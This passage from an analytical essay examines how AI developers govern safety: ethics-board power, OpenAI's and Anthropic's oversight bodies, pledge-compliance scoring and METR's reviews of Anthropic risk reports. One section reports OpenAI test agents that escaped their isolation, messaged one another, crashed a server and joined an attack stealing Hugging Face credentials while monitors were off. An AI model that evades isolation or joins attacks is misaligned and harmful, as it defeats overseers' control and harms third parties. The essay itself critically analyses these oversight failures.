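People who relied on a commitment need notice before it changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day the company announced it. The company's amendment rule allows this because it requires a new version to be published only "prior to or on its effective date". A fairer rule would let a developer tighten its commitments at once but require it to publish any loosening some weeks before it took effect. Employees could then object or resign, customers could reconsider, and legislators could ask whether a law should replace the commitment being withdrawn. Giving notice also does little harm when, as Anthropic said of its own case, the feared situation hasn't arisen.

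A developer that drops a promise should name the promise and give its real reasons for dropping it. Anthropic did this fairly well in 2026. It said that its earlier policy had applied regardless of what others did and that the new one didn't, and it explained why. Google did it badly in 2025, when it discussed competition in a post but didn't mention the promise that competition was supposed to explain dropping.

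A redline, a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion, lets readers check what changed without having to trust the developer's summary. As of May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions linked to redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3. Readers can use them to see, for example, how the weapons threshold moved. The list had no redline for version 3.0, which changed far more than the others combined. The changelog entry calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation. A redline of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, but a table setting each old commitment beside its replacement, or beside the word "removed", would have shown the changes in a few pages.

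Finally, somebody outside the company's management should be able to object before the change takes effect, since the company can't ask everyone it made the promise to. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object but can't block a change, even one that removes a promise to pause, although it can veto the choice of an outside reviewer for a risk report. Letting the trust veto policy changes, at least those that loosen a commitment, would make the board's approval more meaningful.

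## Ethics boards and safety teams: whether they have power

Anthropic's trust can object when the company loosens its safety policy, but it can't stop the change. Many of AI developers' ethics and safety bodies are in a similar position. The members of an ethics board can be sincere and hardworking and still have no effect on what the company builds. Sociologists explained how this happens long before AI safety teams existed.

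### How sincere people end up performing

In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why so many schools, hospitals and firms had elaborate formal structures that bore little relation to their daily work. Their explanation was decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice. It develops roughly as follows:

1. People come to share a belief about what a proper organisation has. In the 1970s this might have been a personnel department, and today it might be an AI safety team.
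2. An organisation with the expected parts finds it easier to attract investors, recruits and official approval. It therefore adds them, whether or not they improve its work.
3. The new part makes demands that get in the way. A safety team, for example, wants time for testing that the launch schedule doesn't allow.
4. Abolishing the team would cost the organisation its good name, and obeying it would cost time and money. The organisation avoids both costs by keeping the team and letting the work go on as before.
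5. Managers avoid looking closely at the gap. They keep goals vague, leave the details to professionals and seldom inspect results. Meyer and Rowan remarked that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them.
6. People inside the organisation assume, in good faith, that their colleagues are doing what their job titles suggest.

An organisation can mislead the public without anybody lying. Birch is the imaginary developer whose test results arrive after the launch. Its safety staff may assume that product managers read their reports, while the product managers may assume that the safety staff would have told them if anything were seriously wrong. The chief executive trusts both groups and tells the public that experts review every model. To discover the problem, somebody would have to follow a report through the company and see whether it changed anything.

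Meyer and Rowan's account fits best where results are hard to see. Customers would soon complain if a car factory ignored its inspectors, but a developer that ignores its safety team may see no sign of trouble for years and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell divided decoupling into two kinds in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and doesn't follow it. A developer might promise to test every model and then skip the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but this achieves little. A developer might run every test, pay for a large testing staff and publish the results, even though the tests don't measure the danger.

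Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors, funders and regulators increasingly check whether organisations carry out their policies. Pressure on AI developers to follow their policies can close the gap between policy and practice while leaving the gap between practice and intended results as wide as before, especially if the people checking count meetings and reports because these are easy to count. Giving a safety team more power doesn't ensure that the tests it enforces are useful, but the team needs power to enforce good tests reliably.

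### A test for power

Biddle and colleagues, whose behavioural account of ethics washing appeared earlier, hold that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power. By an ethics office they mean any part of an organisation that works with other parts, including research and development, to bring AI into line with ethical values, so a safety team counts.

They begin with the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that power is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. To explain how a department acquires it, they use a theory that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. On this theory, a department has power if other departments depend on it, which requires three things:

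- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation.
- It is hard to replace.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of many other departments and that the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

In the French tobacco factories that the sociologist Michel Crozier described, machine breakdowns were almost the only event managers couldn't predict. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, and production couldn't resume until they had done so. They ranked well below the managers but had remarkable influence over the factory. A safety team would be in a similar position if nobody else could judge whether a model was dangerous and no launch could go ahead without the team's judgement.

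The "only if" half of the test is doubtful. Suppose an adviser at Birch has no vote, budget or part in the launch procedure, but persuades the head of product over lunch to delay a model. She has changed what Birch does, so her post isn't merely symbolic. Yet no work would stop if Birch abolished the post, so it fails the centrality condition.

Biddle and colleagues consider the similar objection that an office which only puts up posters might still lead some researchers to think about a harm they would have overlooked. They accept that this could happen but still call the office merely performative. That is hard to reconcile with their own definition, on which a symbolic office doesn't bring about change in the organisation. They could reply that the adviser does have power in Dahl's sense, since the head of product wouldn't otherwise have delayed the model, but that would mean the three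 conditions aren't necessary for power.

The adviser had influence because the head of product was willing to listen, and she can do nothing when he isn't. The more defensible claim is therefore that the public shouldn't rely on a powerless office to uphold a commitment when keeping it would hurt the developer. This fits the definition of enacted responsibility, which depends on what a developer does when its interests conflict.

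The "if" half also has a gap. Suppose Cedar's ethics office deals only with regulators. It predicts what they will ask, only its lawyers understand the rules, and no product can launch without its paperwork. The office meets all three conditions but has never made a model safer. Biddle and colleagues can answer that this isn't a genuine ethics office, because it doesn't promote ethical values in the work. An assessor then has to check both whether the office is genuine and whether it has power.

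Their questions for investigators therefore fall into three groups. The first is about whether the office is genuine: which values it promotes, whether it turns them into specific requirements for research teams, and whether staff can report problems to it in confidence. The second is about power: whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused, and whether other teams obey when it does. The third is about capacity, including the office's budget, the size of its staff compared with the research teams, what information it can collect, who assesses its work, and whether the company can dismiss its members.

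The third group is included because an office with real power can still fail. An under-resourced office might review early research well but have nobody to review finished products. A selectively committed office insists on ethical review except when a deadline is close. A co-opted office does some good but helps conceal misconduct elsewhere, for instance by ensuring that research subjects give consent while hiding a scandal that would cost the company money. Selective commitment is probably the hardest to detect from statistics, because the few releases that skip review may be the ones the company was most anxious to launch.

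Biddle and colleagues also think that a company which advertises an ethics office takes on a duty to answer questions about it, so refusing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. A developer may have good reason to keep a test result secret if it would help someone build a weapon, but it has much less reason to hide how many people its safety team has or whether that team can refuse a launch.

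An outsider with limited time can learn most about the power of an ethics board or safety team by asking whether it can stop a release, whether it ever has, and who can dismiss its members.

### An advisory council and a research team

The answers to all three questions are discouraging for Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 as a source of outside advice on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its eight unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams could ignore their recommendations. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

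The council's dissolution is limited evidence of ethics washing, though people often cite this episode as a clear example. The council never met, so it had no chance to become central to Google's work, and nobody could observe whether Google would have taken its advice. Its design is better evidence, because even a successful council would have been a group of busy outsiders giving advice every three months to a company that changed its products every week. The employees behind the petition had no formal authority over the council, but they had far more effect on Google than it did.

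Microsoft's 2023 layoffs show decoupling inside a company. In March of that year, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The team, which had about thirty members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it was still increasing its investment in the area. But unless someone else took over the team's work, Microsoft kept its rules while doing less to help designers apply them.

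OpenAI's most specific promise to a safety team was a share of its computing power. On 5 July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Research teams compete for compute, which is the processing power used to train and run models.

The promise was less exact than it sounds. "To date" tied the amount to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 10% of the whole after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. The announcement also didn't specify whether the team would have the full amount throughout the four years or have to spread it over them.

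The team apparently got much less than it expected. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said it would integrate the work into its other research.

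Superalignment was a research team, so it had no authority to stop a release, and management could close it at will. The theory of Hickson and colleagues also explains why the promise of compute gave the team so little influence. It depended on other people to hand over the machines, without anyone depending on it in return. OpenAI could have reversed this by giving the team control of a fixed block of machines, so that product teams had to ask it for any spare capacity.

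OpenAI has since closed more teams. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new legal structure, reports that the company dissolved four safety-focused teams over roughly two years. The last, Preparedness, closed shortly before the company's worst safety incident. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and safety researchers spread across a company may influence more projects than they could from a separate team. But they then report to the managers of those projects and can less easily refuse something as a group.

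### What happened to the warnings at OpenAI

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures. The New York Times based this account, published in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), partly on messages it had seen.

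Months later, the models broke out of their test environment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the events largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

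OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the models it used internally. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they didn't run on these tests. Its practice clearly didn't match its policy, just where the two employees had said the problem was.

The emails reached people who could have slowed the tests, so they didn't fail because employees lacked a way to raise concerns. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. The employees could inform executives but couldn't make them wait, which is also the position of Birch's adviser once the head of product stops listening.

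A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its AI development. Hindsight can also distort such cases, because employees of any large company send many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. Judging how OpenAI handles warnings in general would require knowing how many it received and how many led it to change something.

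Other evidence suggests these two emails weren't isolated. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who described warnings to leaders and the board dating back to before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These warnings were about a different danger, that outsiders such as foreign governments could steal the company's technology. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including its model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

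In August 2026, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Committing so many scarce staff is evidence of real change. The reassignment came a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that public embarrassment prompted the change after years of internal warnings had failed to.

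### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

A board of directors, unlike any employee, can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

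Legally, nobody could overrule that board. But OpenAI could replace its directors in a few days, and not several hundred AI researchers. Biddle and colleagues list employees who are hard to replace among the groups that can give an ethics office power, by threatening to quit if the company ignores it. In 2023 such employees used the same threat against OpenAI's board. An assessor who reads only the legal documents will miss this kind of power.

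When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions under which the state agreed not to object. The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

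The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can even halt a release, including when the model is within the thresholds of OpenAI's safety framework. This is a much stronger power than Google's council had, and stronger than any the White House Accord gives a board committee.

The committee appears to have used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had delayed a model. He said the company hadn't resisted. This is the best evidence that any of the bodies discussed here has affected releases, but the lack of resistance might mean either that managers respect the committee's authority or that its requests were easy to meet. To tell the difference,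 we would need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether a rival was about to launch.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision showed restraint, but it is evidence of the committee's power only if the committee was prepared to insist on it.

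The committee's main weakness is its lack of independence. The foundation's board chooses its own members and assigns them to committees. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman, whose work the foundation is meant to oversee. People who want to keep their seats may hesitate to stop a launch their colleagues have just approved. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported at the time of the agreement that the extent of this overlap was a big unanswered question.

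The agreement is meant to limit the problem. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives its information. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, must serve only the foundation. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as probably a public relations move, because it followed the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but if OpenAI had wanted a quiet director, it could have chosen someone less likely to recognise a dangerous model, so the choice counts in its favour.

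The earlier appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, in July 2026, are less reassuring because each man runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, and OpenAI's own compliance officer helps provide it.

The committee may also be under-resourced. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to give away money. Under the agreement, the company must supply the staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The foundation could therefore demand a team of engineers for the committee at any time, unless the nine directors who sit on both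 boards opposed it.

The Hugging Face attack would have been a good test of the committee, because the committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. In principle, it could have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, its power under the agreement to halt a model was of no use.

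### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more independence and less direct control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The trustees may not directly hold shares in Anthropic, and the trust elects a majority of its board. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

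| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, even if the model is within OpenAI's thresholds | Directly, only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on risks from rivals' models; otherwise through the directors it elects |
| Has it done so? | Two formal requests for delay | No publicly known case |
| Who chooses its members? | The foundation's board, most of whose directors also serve the company | The existing trustees |
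| Who chooses the company's directors? | The foundation's board appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority |

Electing directors is a slow way to stop a release. If the trust thought a model was dangerous, it would have to persuade the directors it had already elected or replace them, and its directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That could take weeks, while a launch takes a day. The power is better suited to correcting a company that has been heading in the wrong direction for a year. It may also influence decisions without being used, because an executive who knows the trust controls most board seats has a reason to avoid a confrontation. Such influence leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't tell whether it exists.

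The founders' votes matter most if someone tries to change the trust. Its powers have no end date, but Anthropic can amend them. When the company first described the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Under such a rule, holders of 50.1% of the vote can block any amendment but need other shareholders' votes to pass one. If a simple majority were enough, the founders could rewrite the trust by themselves. The size of the required majority therefore matters as much as the trust's power over the board.

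The founders' control could also protect safety. Public shareholders will have almost no say, so they can't easily push the company to release a model early to raise the share price. But this protection depends on the founders' judgement, and one of them is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose decisions the trust exists to check. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

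OpenAI's experience in 2023 is also a warning here. If a trust-elected board dismissed Amodei, it would be removing a founder whom many employees joined the company to work for. Nobody knows whether the trust's legal power would survive that. The trust has never publicly opposed the company, so its power remains untested, like a pledge that has never required a sacrifice.

### Whether employees are free to speak

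Much of what outsiders know about these bodies comes from current and former employees, so a developer that stops employees from talking about them also hides whether they work. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed.

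Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign the agreement and expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. But the threat alone could keep former employees quiet, so while it was in force, their silence was not evidence that they were satisfied.

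Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms similar to OpenAI's, and it told the people affected that it wouldn't enforce them. In its safety framework that October, it ruled out any non-disparagement clause that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked developers to give up agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked developers to protect employees who go public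 after other routes fail. This last request is the most contentious, because an employee can be mistaken about a danger or disclose something that helps an attacker. The letter partly addresses this objection by making publicity a last resort and accepting that companies may protect trade secrets.

Developers now offer more ways to report a problem. Anthropic's 2024 framework set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy to its responsible scaling officer, and a separate route to the board for complaints about that officer. OpenAI also has internal channels. Since November 2026, it has let outside evaluators work inside the company under protocols that cover discussions with employees, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California law also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

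The usefulness of a reporting channel depends on who receives the warnings. A developer could show that its channels work by publishing each year how many safety warnings it received, how long it took to answer them and how many changed a test or a launch date. These figures would not help an attacker. The developer should also send serious warnings to two places at once. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives in 2026 reached people with the authority to delay the tests, but those people wanted the models out on time. If a copy had gone automatically to Kolter's committee, it would have reached people who could halt a release and had no launch date to meet.

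## Whether developers did what they said

Outsiders rarely learn whether an internal warning delayed a developer's launch. Most people who check whether developers kept their safety commitments have had to rely on what the companies publish, and evaluators have only recently begun to see much of the evidence behind those publications.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The most systematic check on published evidence is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House pledges on thirty indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledges. They worked as follows:

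1. They collected what each company had published about its own practices by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, system cards and blog posts. They ignored press reports and leaks.
2. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for further documents on each indicator, and checked what it found.
3. Two of the researchers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, citing a source. A 1 meant that the company's documents were enough to show it had done what that part of the pledge required.
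4. If the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled the score.

A company's total is the percentage of the thirty indicators on which it scored 1.

The two scorers judged sixteen companies on thirty indicators and initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is weaker than it sounds, because two people who awarded points at random to half the cases would agree about 50% of the time. The vague wording of the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

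In their pledges, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". On the indicator for this pledge, Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team it had set up four years earlier, but scored 0 because it gave no clear evidence of the team's power. Amazon, which described training its employees in fairness and privacy, also scored 0. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, scored 1. Wang and colleagues credit them with making trust and safety assessments part of the pre-launch process and authorising their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

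This standard is sensible because it requires a team to have power as well as to exist. But the scorers could apply it only to documents. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, so Inflection's documents may have still described a safety team after much of it had left.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The companies' average score was 53%, and it varied widely by pledge.

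| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper is inconsistent about one of them, the software company Palantir. One table gives it full marks for this pledge, which would raise the average score to 23%.

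The average score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because Anthropic received all four points for having nothing to mark, as it made no models that produced audio or images. Excluding that pledge, Anthropic's total would be 20 out of 26, or 77%.

The totals also count every indicator equally, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much as protecting model weights. A company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90%. That score would be a poor measure of how well it had kept its word, since a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards covered by the other pledges.

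The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each pledge and whether they would have done it anyway. Few companies would be comfortable answering the second question, but without an answer an assessor can't tell whether a pledge changed what a company did or only described what it was already doing.

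### Disclosure is not conduct

The study's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclose. Only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven without disclosing it and score zero on them. Adobe does red-team its image generator, Firefly, but it scored 0 for internal red-teaming because its documents didn't make clear which risks the testing covered. Secrecy can also be prudent, since a full description of how a developer protects its model weights would help thieves steal them.

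Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this. They reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security. They also point out that relying on companies' own publications is fair in one respect, because every company can raise its score by publishing more. But this also means a company can easily raise its score without improving safety.

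Some points took almost no effort to earn. All sixteen companies earned one for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for any constructive step, even where the same company's other conduct conflicted with it.

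Birch, whose test results arrive after the launch, would score well under these rules. It could truthfully publish a list of its outside testers, the dangers they looked for and what they found. A scorer would have no reason to withhold the points for red-teaming, because the pledge doesn't require results before launch.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated an insider's account of the GPT-4o tests, which OpenAI had squeezed into a week. The insider said staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Both accounts can be right, because the marks were based on documents available at the end of that year.

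Transformer also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of their pledges, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report certain flaws, but their schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The pledge was worded so loosely that these schemes arguably met it.

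A low score is therefore a good reason to question a company, but a high score is weak evidence that its models are safe. The scores are most reliable for public reporting, because publishing the document is what the company promised to do.

### Late frameworks and a missing report

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The deadline makes that part of their pledges easy to check.

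Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their safety frameworks before they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI produced a draft that month and said it would revise it within three months. It didn't finish the revision until August, after it had released a new flagship model, Grok 4. In December 2025, METR's list of frameworks still lacked six signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Some of them may have published policies that METR doesn't count as safety frameworks.

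Even the ten signatories on the list include Cohere, whose framework has no thresholds, although thresholds were the heart of the Seoul promise.

The best-known dispute over these pledges concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, then its most capable, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It called the release experimental and said it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short version of the report on 16 April and a fuller one later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

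Google's defence assumes that a company hasn't released a model if it calls the release an experiment. This is hard to accept, because people need to know about a model's dangers as soon as the public can use it. OpenAI had a better excuse the same spring for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1. It said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and the White House pledge covered only frontier models.

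An annual score would miss Google's lapse, because anyone who checked at the end of 2025 would have found a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and awarded the point. For promises tied to a release, an assessor should record both whether a report exists and when it was published.

### When the promises themselves get weaker

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported in July 2026 that a third-party review had found that the leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The finding is consistent with developers' revisions to their frameworks, such as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. It also reveals a problem with scoring compliance.

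Suppose two developers, Alder and Cedar, each make ten promises. Alder keeps nine and breaks one. Cedar keeps the five it finds convenient and deletes the rest from its website. If an assessor compares each company's conduct with its current promises, Alder scores 90% and Cedar scores 100%. If the assessor uses the original ten, Cedar's score falls to 50%. A fair assessor would report both figures, along with any good reasons Cedar gave for the deletions.

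The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, avoids this problem by grading companies' practices instead of whether they kept their promises. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies on that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people.

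Expert graders can mark down an empty policy that would earn a point under a yes-or-no rule. But their grades depend on what they think safety requires, and another panel might disagree. A bad grade doesn't mean a company broke its word, because it may never have promised what the experts wanted. The index is therefore better for comparing companies' practices than for deciding whether any of them is sincere. It also relies mostly on public information, which is the main weakness of the White House scores.

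### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. It published one in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Readers can confirm from the dates that the company roughly kept to its schedule, but it is much harder to judge whether the reports establish what they claim. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review parts of them using unpublished material.

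The February report claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable released model, would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did too well on most of the standard tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

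Five of the sixteen participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also warned that questioning only the employees who had given worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

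METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its report didn't give enough evidence to support it, which is a serious fault in a document meant to justify using a model.

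The August report received a similar verdict on misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

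Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, it becomes less safe as it improves, and Anthropic's business is improving models. A developer that has promised to keep risk low should want its next report to rely more on safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade the monitoring. But the omission also made the company look better, and only a reader with access to both versions could have noticed it.

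The October review was still a limited check. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It did neither, and it deserves some credit for letting such blunt criticism appear. But when a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it chose not to block, so the published reviews can't show whether there were harsher ones.

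### More access and more redactions

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test results and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

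METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It stressed the uncertainty, saying it wouldn't be surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3. On the main public measure, an index that combines many test results, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

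METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't examine it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable safety argument, but a company protecting its commercial lead would say the same, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart.

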